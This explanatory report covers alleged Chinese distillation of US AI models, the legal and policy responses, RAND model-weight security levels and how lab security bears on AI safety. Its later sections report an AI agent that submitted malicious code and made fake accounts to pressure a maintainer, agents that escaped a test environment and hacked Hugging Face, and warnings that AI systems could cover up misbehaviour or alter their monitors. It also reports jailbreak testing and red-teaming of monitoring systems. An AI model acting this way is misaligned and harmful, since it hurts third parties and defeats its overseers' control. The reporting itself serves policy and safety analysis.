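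Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic used them in the same post to argue that Chinese progress had wrongly made American chip controls look ineffective.

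The basic charge is still credible. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns, although the one Google described involved only 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Toner called the evidence strong. Lambert thinks the copying matters less than Anthropic implies, but he doesn't dispute that it happened. None of the three accused companies had responded when TechInformed covered the story.

Anthropic later reported an even larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might make. An account with that volume would not stand out, so Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts.

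### The government takes up the charge

By then the White House had adopted the companies' complaint. In his memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and prompts designed to bypass models' rules, to extract capabilities from American models. He said they could then release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But he said the copies fell short of the originals, and that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results.

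The memo promised little that would hurt those doing the copying. The administration planned to share intelligence, to help American companies coordinate, and to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, ASIS International reported. Lawfare called the memo "governmental fist-shaking". Some coverage also blurred the difference between distillation and hacking. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, although distillation uses the same public service as ordinary customers.

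In July, soon after the release of Kimi K3, Kratsios named a company, alleging that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published on 8 September. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

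They add that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". This charge is weaker than it may sound, because David Sacks had publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, and any Chinese official who followed the news knew of the claim by September 2026. The agencies don't say in that phrase that Beijing ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results.

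The agencies also object that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million leaves out "the true cost" of the distilled data. The figure is certainly incomplete, because it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research, according to DeepSeek's own technical report. But buying the answers would have been cheap. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into its smaller models. At GPT-4o's list price of roughly $10 per million tokens, that much text would cost about $40,000. If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's answers, it mainly saved the cost of building the model that produced them, which OpenAI had already paid.

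### Dates that do not fit

The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used, so readers can check parts of their account. They say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Model on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | Public release | Before R1? | By mid-2025? |
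|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used. They may refer to small versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

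DeepSeek's naming may explain some of this. It kept the names V3 and R1 for updated versions, including an R1 update in May 2025 and several V3 updates later that year, and the agencies may have meant these as well. But nobody outside Anthropic could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, so either the campaign continued into the autumn and the stated period is wrong, or the list of models is wrong.

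Surprisingly, o1 is also missing from the agencies' list. OpenAI originally suspected that DeepSeek had obtained the hidden reasoning traces of o1, the model that R1 seemed to match, and the agencies say that DeepSeek was after reasoning abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the only listed models that were clearly available in time for the first R1, don't produce reasoning traces.

The lists for other companies have similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence that allows almost any use. Moonshot could download it and collect as many answers as it liked without an OpenAI account.

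These errors make the advisory poor evidence that distillation produced the first R1, the model that caused so much alarm. They don't show that the campaigns were invented. An analyst who merged records from different periods and sources might easily produce lists like these, and the advisory's account of MiniMax and Moonshot broadly fits what Anthropic had published in February.

### What the accused say

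DeepSeek had answered that claim a year earlier. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They admitted that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by AI. That text could also explain why a Chinese model occasionally says it is ChatGPT, although Lambert thinks some say they are Claude because they were trained on reasoning traces.

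Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to Kratsios that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The short gap doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can add distilled answers late in training without starting again. Moonshot may also have had more time, since Fable 5 already had a published benchmark score in mid-June, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. Even so, Lambert judges that Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3. The agencies repeated the accusation in September and said that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable 5 data, but they didn't say when.

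DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the advisory, Chan reports. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, said the allegations had no legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The agencies provided some evidence but did not publish records that anyone else could check. The state-run Global Times, which ran the article, overstated this when it complained that they had provided none.

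The commerce ministry had also said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. For example, Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and allows this. The ministry is right that both countries use the technique, but the American complaint is about using it without permission.

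Sequoia points out that these rules bar American developers from training competing models on answers from GPT or Claude, but let them train those models on answers from Chinese models that allegedly learned from GPT and Claude.

### Theft, espionage or a broken contract

Using a model's answers to build a competitor breaks the contract that every customer accepts, but it is much less clear whether it breaks any other law. American copyright law generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. Several experts in Shen's article made this point when they rejected the word "theft".

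Trade-secret law might fit better. It bars people from acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). Someone who opens an account under a false name to study a model's answers is arguably doing both. It is also hard to call an answer secret when the company sells it to anyone who asks. A hidden reasoning trace is easier to call secret, because the company tries to conceal it. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation "could potentially" count as acquiring trade secrets improperly.

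According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may apply more directly, because the companies used fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain, so the government would have to show that the false accounts gave the companies access to something off limits to them. It would also have trouble bringing the accused to trial in the United States.

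Economic espionage is even harder to prove because, as the Ding case showed, prosecutors need evidence that the thief meant the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Proof that an official knew what a company was doing isn't enough.

On the public evidence, the campaigns used deception to breach contracts. No court appears to have decided whether they were also theft. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuit the day after its February disclosure, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Calling the campaigns "espionage" is misleading unless the Chinese state played a larger role than the agencies allege.

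The government can act without a conviction. Just Security proposes restricting exports to the companies first, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that the companies threaten national security, and imposing full sanctions if they carry on. It warns that Beijing could retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals. It advises against relying at first on the 2022 law that Washington later used against Ding's start-up, because it is unclear whether a model's answers qualify as trade secrets under that law.

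Many people also find the complaint hard to accept from companies that trained their models on other people's work. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, after they accused it of downloading pirated copies. Elon Musk said Anthropic was itself guilty of stealing training data "at massive scale". Just Security replies that American courts can already hold AI companies responsible for infringing copyright, and that the government has its own interest in keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. That interest gives the government a reason to get involved, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic's conduct.

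### What the answers amount to

The February figures allow a rough estimate of how much training data the companies collected. Lambert assumes that each exchange contained between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. If a company made *N* exchanges with an average of ℓ tokens each, it collected

$$T = N \times \ell$$

tokens. The table also includes Anthropic's later figure for Alibaba.

| Company | Exchanges | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
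|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 720 billion |

These totals are large for fine-tuning. OpenThoughts 3, a well-known public set of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. The set used to fine-tune Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would have been reasonable. MiniMax could have filled such a set from Claude's answers alone.

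The copied answers contain little text compared with the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even the highest estimate of what Alibaba copied is less than 5 percent of that. A company therefore still has to build a capable model of its own before the copied answers are much use.

Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and suspects that a small team was running an experiment. That may be slightly too dismissive, because at the upper estimate the exchanges contained nearly as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its smaller models. But DeepSeek used them for several purposes, including grading answers, which produces little text worth copying.

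The estimate for MiniMax may be too high, because a model fixing a program needs many exchanges, and each may repeat most of the earlier ones. If a typical task took 20 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would cover 650,000 tasks. That is still close to the roughly one million prompts that Lambert says a fine-tuning set usually contains.

This covers only the traffic Anthropic detected. The companies may have collected as much from OpenAI and Google, or from Claude through undetected accounts.

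### How much of the lead it explains

Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off the American lead. Epoch AI has made the best attempt at an estimate. Leading American companies have about ten times as much computing power as many of their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI found that models that had learned from stronger ones often needed several times less computing power to reach similar scores. It therefore "weakly" guesses that distillation makes the tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

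The growth rates used earlier to check Anthropic's forecast can turn this guess into time. If effective computing power grows tenfold each year, and distillation is worth *k* times as much computing power to a follower, then it brings the follower closer by

$$\Delta t = 12\,\log_{10} k\ \text{months}$$

A threefold gain would be worth almost six months, and a twofold gain three to four months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so losing a threefold gain would nearly double the gap.

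This probably overstates the effect. Epoch AI's evidence comes partly from small models and from a few benchmarks on which distilled models do especially well. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do worse on other tasks. It also finds that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) spent much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Companies that relied mainly on copying would have less need to experiment.

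Lambert doubts that the benefit can be expressed in months, and thinks it is shrinking. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers contributes less to a model's final performance than it used to, as reinforcement learning contributes more. Open-weight models have also become good enough to serve as teachers, which gives Chinese companies a lawful alternative to Claude and GPT.

The agencies' claim that distillation is "the critical core" of Chinese AI development therefore goes beyond the public evidence. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can distill on a large scale without depending on it. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up, and that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, mattered at least as much. She also said public information could not settle the question. The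 agencies may have secret evidence that settles it.

Better evidence may come as American companies make copying harder. The reported delay of Z.AI's flagship model suggests that some Chinese developers do rely on copying. Interconnected, a technology blog, predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. ByteDance is not among the six companies the agencies named. If Chinese models fell well behind over the next year while their supply of chips stayed the same, that would support the agencies' view, but a short delay followed by a recovery would support Lambert's.

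That test requires American companies to stop the copying, and Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* doubts that they can. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so the answers are less useful for training. Toner warns that measures against distillation are also likely to catch legitimate customers.

### Whether the copies lose their safeguards

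The American companies and the White House say distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anthropic argues that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Just Security says academic and industry research suggests the same, but does not name any studies. Kratsios's memo raised a different concern, about mechanisms that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

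Some safeguards are likely to be lost when a model is trained on another model's answers. The new model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains refusals, and a company that wants coding skills will collect answers about code rather than refusals. Anthropic also has safeguards outside the model, such as separate systems that watch for misuse and the ability to close a customer's account, and these don't carry over to someone else's model.

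At least one of the accused companies has released a model with weak safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI tested an updated version of R1 using a common technique for getting around refusals. The model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test.

That result doesn't show that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek may have put less work into safety training, which a company that copied nothing could also have done. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with and without another model's answers, give both versions the same safety training, and compare which requests they refuse. Anthropic's February post doesn't describe such a test.

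Whether the developer copied from Claude matters less for models with published weights, because users can remove the refusals either way. Distillation can still make removing them more dangerous by giving the model abilities earlier than it would otherwise have gained them. How much more dangerous depends on how many months earlier, which has not been measured.

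## How laboratories defend themselves against states

Monitoring customers' accounts may hinder distillation, but protecting the weights and the secrets behind them from a spy service takes guards, vetted staff and isolated computers. Laboratories and their critics often rate such defences on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military.

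### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and for each class defined a security level (SL), the protection needed to stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
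|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, data centres run by established cloud companies |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of defence |
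| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, occasional tests of employees' integrity, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

SL3 is the lowest level designed to stop an insider such as Ding. The same government could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, which differ in the priority it gives to stealing the model. RAND assumes the leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones.

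RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. If a thief could try several independent routes, and route *i* would succeed with probability *q*ᵢ, the chance that at least one works is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i)$$

RAND groups its 38 attack methods into nine categories. Suppose a laboratory has cut the risk in eight of them to 1 percent each but has left one, say bribery, at 50 percent. The total risk is 54 percent. Cutting each of the eight smaller risks tenfold would lower the total only to about 50 percent.

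One defence takes advantage of the size of the weights. Copying *S* bytes over a link that carries *b* bits per second takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{b}\ \text{seconds}$$

A thief could copy a three-terabyte model over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second in under seven hours. If hardware limited the link to one megabit per second, the theft would take about nine months, by which time the model would be old. But that link would carry only enough text for several hundred people to use the model at once. Some of RAND's experts thought companies could impose such limits at little cost, while others thought the limits would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

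RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It thought off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. Companies would first have to develop some of the measures and would probably need help from the national security community, and RAND expected some of the work to take years. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. At one extreme was the view that SL3 is enough against any attacker, and at the other the view that no system would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

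### Plans for the highest level

The most detailed plan for reaching SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this does not commit their companies to anything.

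The draft assumes an attacker that has the equivalent of 1,000 experts with knowledge years ahead of anything public, and that spends years and up to $1 billion on the operation. To defend against it, the laboratory builds a network with no outside connections. Only computers in the network's "weight enclaves" handle the most sensitive weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the laboratory has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails.

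Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. They also want AI chips that protect the weights even when the computer around them is compromised. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the computer's main processor for this protection. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a laboratory that wants them in 2028 has to ask for them early.

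Limits on outgoing data do not protect algorithmic secrets, because a page of text would pass through the one-megabit link in a fraction of a second. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al.) extended RAND's scale to these secrets, listing 44 ways to steal them and proposing five matching levels. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of a secret that their work requires. At the top two levels, a laboratory might also have to move researchers into isolated facilities and restrict their travel, remote work and communication.

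### What the companies promise

The laboratories' safety frameworks specify the safeguards, including protection against theft, that a model needs once it becomes capable of certain kinds of harm. None of the three leading American companies appears to promise that it can stop a top-priority operation by a state.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is the most specific. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly increase the harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level adds measures such as insider-risk teams and background checks to SL2, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, describes this level as a higher bar than Google had set before.

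Google accepts that states might want a model that is very good at hacking, but argues that the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt. For biological and similar weapons, it reasons that the groups a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more skilled thief could steal the weights and sell or publish them.

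For AI research, Google recommends SL3 once its models have substantially sped up progress in AI, and SL4 once they can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. The SL5 Task Force considers a laboratory approaching full automation a primary case for SL5, one level higher than Google recommends for roughly the same danger.

Google also reserves the option to accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models. It says its recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them, which is true of some risks, because a thief can rob the least protected company. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

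Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, but the security standard it applied to its strongest models was not meant to stop states that targeted the company specifically. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic believes it might otherwise fall behind, and that this would be bad for safety.

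According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic kept its existing protections for all its models and added insiders to the threats they must cover. It recommended SL4 for the industry but did not promise to meet it. Mowshowitz objects that if people need SL4 to be safe, anything less from Anthropic is presumably not enough. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, apparently most recently in July.

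OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the hardest to place on RAND's scale because it names no RAND level and no type of attacker. It lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening, limits on access to unreleased models and outside audits. An auditor could check that OpenAI encrypts its weights without learning whether the company expects to stop a criminal gang or China's Ministry of State Security.

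OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release when a model reaches a "High" level of capability, and also during development when it reaches the "Critical" level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by an outside observer, pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and that the company was rewriting the framework.

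Outsiders have little evidence of what level the laboratories have reached. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-lead, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun work on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was an informal guess based on conversations with the companies. It is now 18 months old, but no public audit appears to have replaced it. If it was right, most laboratories were not yet ready for a determined insider, let alone a state.

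### Tents and vetting

The companies have become more worried about insiders. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and says it vets them strictly. At Meta, employees outside the superintelligence team cannot enter the building where it works, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

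These are sensible measures against someone who looks at a screen or plants a recorder. They also bring in experience that the companies lacked. Lohn described many of the companies as relative upstarts that sophisticated spies had rarely targeted before. But the Financial Times relied partly on a person familiar with each company's plans, and a list of measures doesn't show how well they work. A tent would not have stopped Ding from pasting documents into a notes app, or kept the hacker out of OpenAI's messaging system in 2023.

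### What government can add

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that SL5 needs powers only the government has. The government can investigate foreign spies and negotiate with other governments, and it already runs isolated facilities at secure sites. Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful about what companies can build themselves. They adapt the government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence so that a company's own security chief can approve the building. They are less sure about vetting staff. Their draft sorts staff into five tiers, with interviews of employees and their references for the most sensitive jobs, and calls this the best private approximation of a government clearance. They leave open whether it could catch someone a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

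Ordinary security clearances would be a poor solution. Thiergart said that they take too long for the industry, and that a very high proportion of the laboratories' technical staff are not US citizens, some of whom may be irreplaceable. She wants a new vetting system that is open to any foreigner who can pass it.

The US government's help has been patchy so far. Defense One notes that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research. Lohn wants the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to share warnings with the laboratories, but says layoffs have left CISA short of staff.

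In December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading AI companies top-secret intelligence about China's AI programmes. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) says that one current and two former officials confirmed this. Officials also named Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the briefings are. The CIA declined to comment.

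Some of this would be ordinary defensive help. American agencies regularly warn companies about hackers trying to steal their technology, and a laboratory that knows which of its secrets Chinese spies want can guard those first. Telling companies where China's AI work is succeeding or stuck would depart from past policy, because it could help them compete. For decades the CIA avoided spying on foreign companies to benefit American ones. Its leaders thought its job was national security, and feared that giving secrets to chosen companies would distort the market.

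President Obama put the rule in writing in 2014, after failing to persuade China to stop stealing commercial secrets. President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeated that giving American companies a commercial advantage is "not a legitimate objective" for collecting foreign trade secrets. The CIA did not tell the Post how the briefings fit with that order.

The agency might argue that the order limits why it collects information, and that it watches Chinese AI for national security. The CIA also set a precedent during the Cold War, when it stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors. But those contractors used the plans to build weapons for the government, while OpenAI and Google sell to everyone. Smaller competitors that get no briefings could fairly complain.

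### Why a company may spend too little

The financial cost of strong security is hard to estimate from public documents. It would include special buildings, custom hardware, guards and a permanent vetting staff, and RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. Slower research may matter more than the expense, because researchers learn from one another's failed experiments, and a company that separates its teams will repeat some of them. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that top engineers would refuse to move to remote data centres in the desert.

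*AI Security Priorities* explains why companies would underinvest even without competitors. The company pays for all of its security, but much of the benefit goes to people outside it. Suppose that a theft would cost the company *L*, and that every additional *k* dollars of security spending cuts the remaining risk by 63 percent. The company does best to stop spending when the remaining probability of theft has fallen to

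$$p^* = \frac{k}{L}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that *k* is $50 million and *L* is $1 billion. The company then stops spending on security once the risk of theft is down to 5 percent. If the theft would cost the whole country $10 billion, the country would be best served by a risk of 0.5 percent, which would cost the company about $115 million more to reach. That spending would reduce the country's expected loss by $450 million but the company's own by only $45 million, so the company doesn't spend the money. In general, if the country's loss is *n* times the company's, the company accepts *n* times the risk that would be best for the country.

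Competition makes this worse. A laboratory that is two months ahead of its nearest American rival would lose its lead in 20 months if security measures slowed its research by 10 percent and the rival adopted none. A rule that applied to every American laboratory would remove this disadvantage against domestic rivals. Lohn thinks a federal law could set specific standards for companies large enough to afford them, since the laws in California and New York contain only general requirements. If Congress doesn't pass one, CISA might be able to issue binding directives, as another agency has for pipelines and railways. Thiergart prefers rewards, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for laboratories that reach a high level of security.

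The SL5 Task Force tries to reduce the burden by having laboratories prepare what takes longest now, such as buildings and chips, and accept restrictions on research only when they need them. It expects that need to arise when AI is close to doing AI research by itself. A company would then have the strongest reasons to protect its models but would also lose the most by slowing down.

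## Where security helps AI safety and where it hinders it

Limiting the data that can leave an AI laboratory can stop both a thief and an AI system that tries to copy itself elsewhere. But rules that hide information from spies usually also hide it from safety researchers, regulators and the public.

### Keeping a model behind its safeguards

A thief running stolen weights could remove the model's refusals and would also escape the safeguards that operate outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such safeguard, classifiers that monitor Claude's conversations in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware.

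A July 2026 test gave some idea of what that thief would have. The UK's AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards off and internet access on. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute was trying to measure the danger and says no harm resulted, but a thief might intend harm.

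Security delays this kind of misuse more than it prevents it, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking within months, and attackers then don't need to steal a model. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix the software flaws that the new models find.

A well-protected lead also gives developers time. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a rival is four to eight months behind, a six-week delay uses up between a sixth and a third of the lead, while theft of the model could erase all of it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though outsiders can't check most of those choices.

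### When the insider is an AI system

Laboratories now give AI agents accounts, tools and permission to change code. An agent that acts against its developers' wishes is in much the same position as a disloyal employee, and narrow permissions, activity logs and limits on outgoing data guard against both. But the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face got past barriers of this kind.

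Other defences against spies don't work on AI systems. Background checks are no use for vetting an AI system, and an agent may be able to alter the software that monitors it. METR, which tests frontier models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants laboratories to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

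Outsiders can help find flaws in how AI companies monitor their agents. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. A human intruder might have been able to exploit some of the same gaps, so fixing them probably improved both safety and security.

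### What secrecy hides

Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a confidential version, where its best guess was a speedup factor only slightly under two. Anthropic thought this guess was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the confidential version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

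METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers with only the public version of the risk report would have had trouble reaching that conclusion.

METR also studied the speed-up from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

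Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This motive is commercial, but it is also reasonable on safety grounds, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time.

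Redactions do less damage on other subjects. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for signs that AI agents might turn against their developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it.

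The difference probably comes from the subject matter. A company can describe how a model deceived someone without revealing how it trained the model, but evidence of how quickly it is improving its models consists largely of algorithmic secrets. As AI does more of the research, the public will have a greater need for evidence of that pace, which laboratories have the most reason to hide.

Secrecy can also keep a laboratory's own staff from seeing risks, because a safety researcher can't warn about a training method that only another team knows about. A government order had a similar effect at Anthropic in June 2026. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before any foreigner, including one working in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality,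 so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. Until the government lifted the order on 30 June, any foreigners on Anthropic's safety teams could not use its two newest models.

### Safety research that stays private

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends partly on publishing safety methods that competitors can adopt to make their own models safer. If Anthropic kept these methods secret, they would protect only its own customers.

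Companies might hesitate to publish safety research that also improves their products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published training from human feedback in 2017 as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, and developers in both America and China now use versions of it. It made models better behaved, but also much more useful, and helped turn them into successful products. A company that made a similar discovery today might well keep it secret. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

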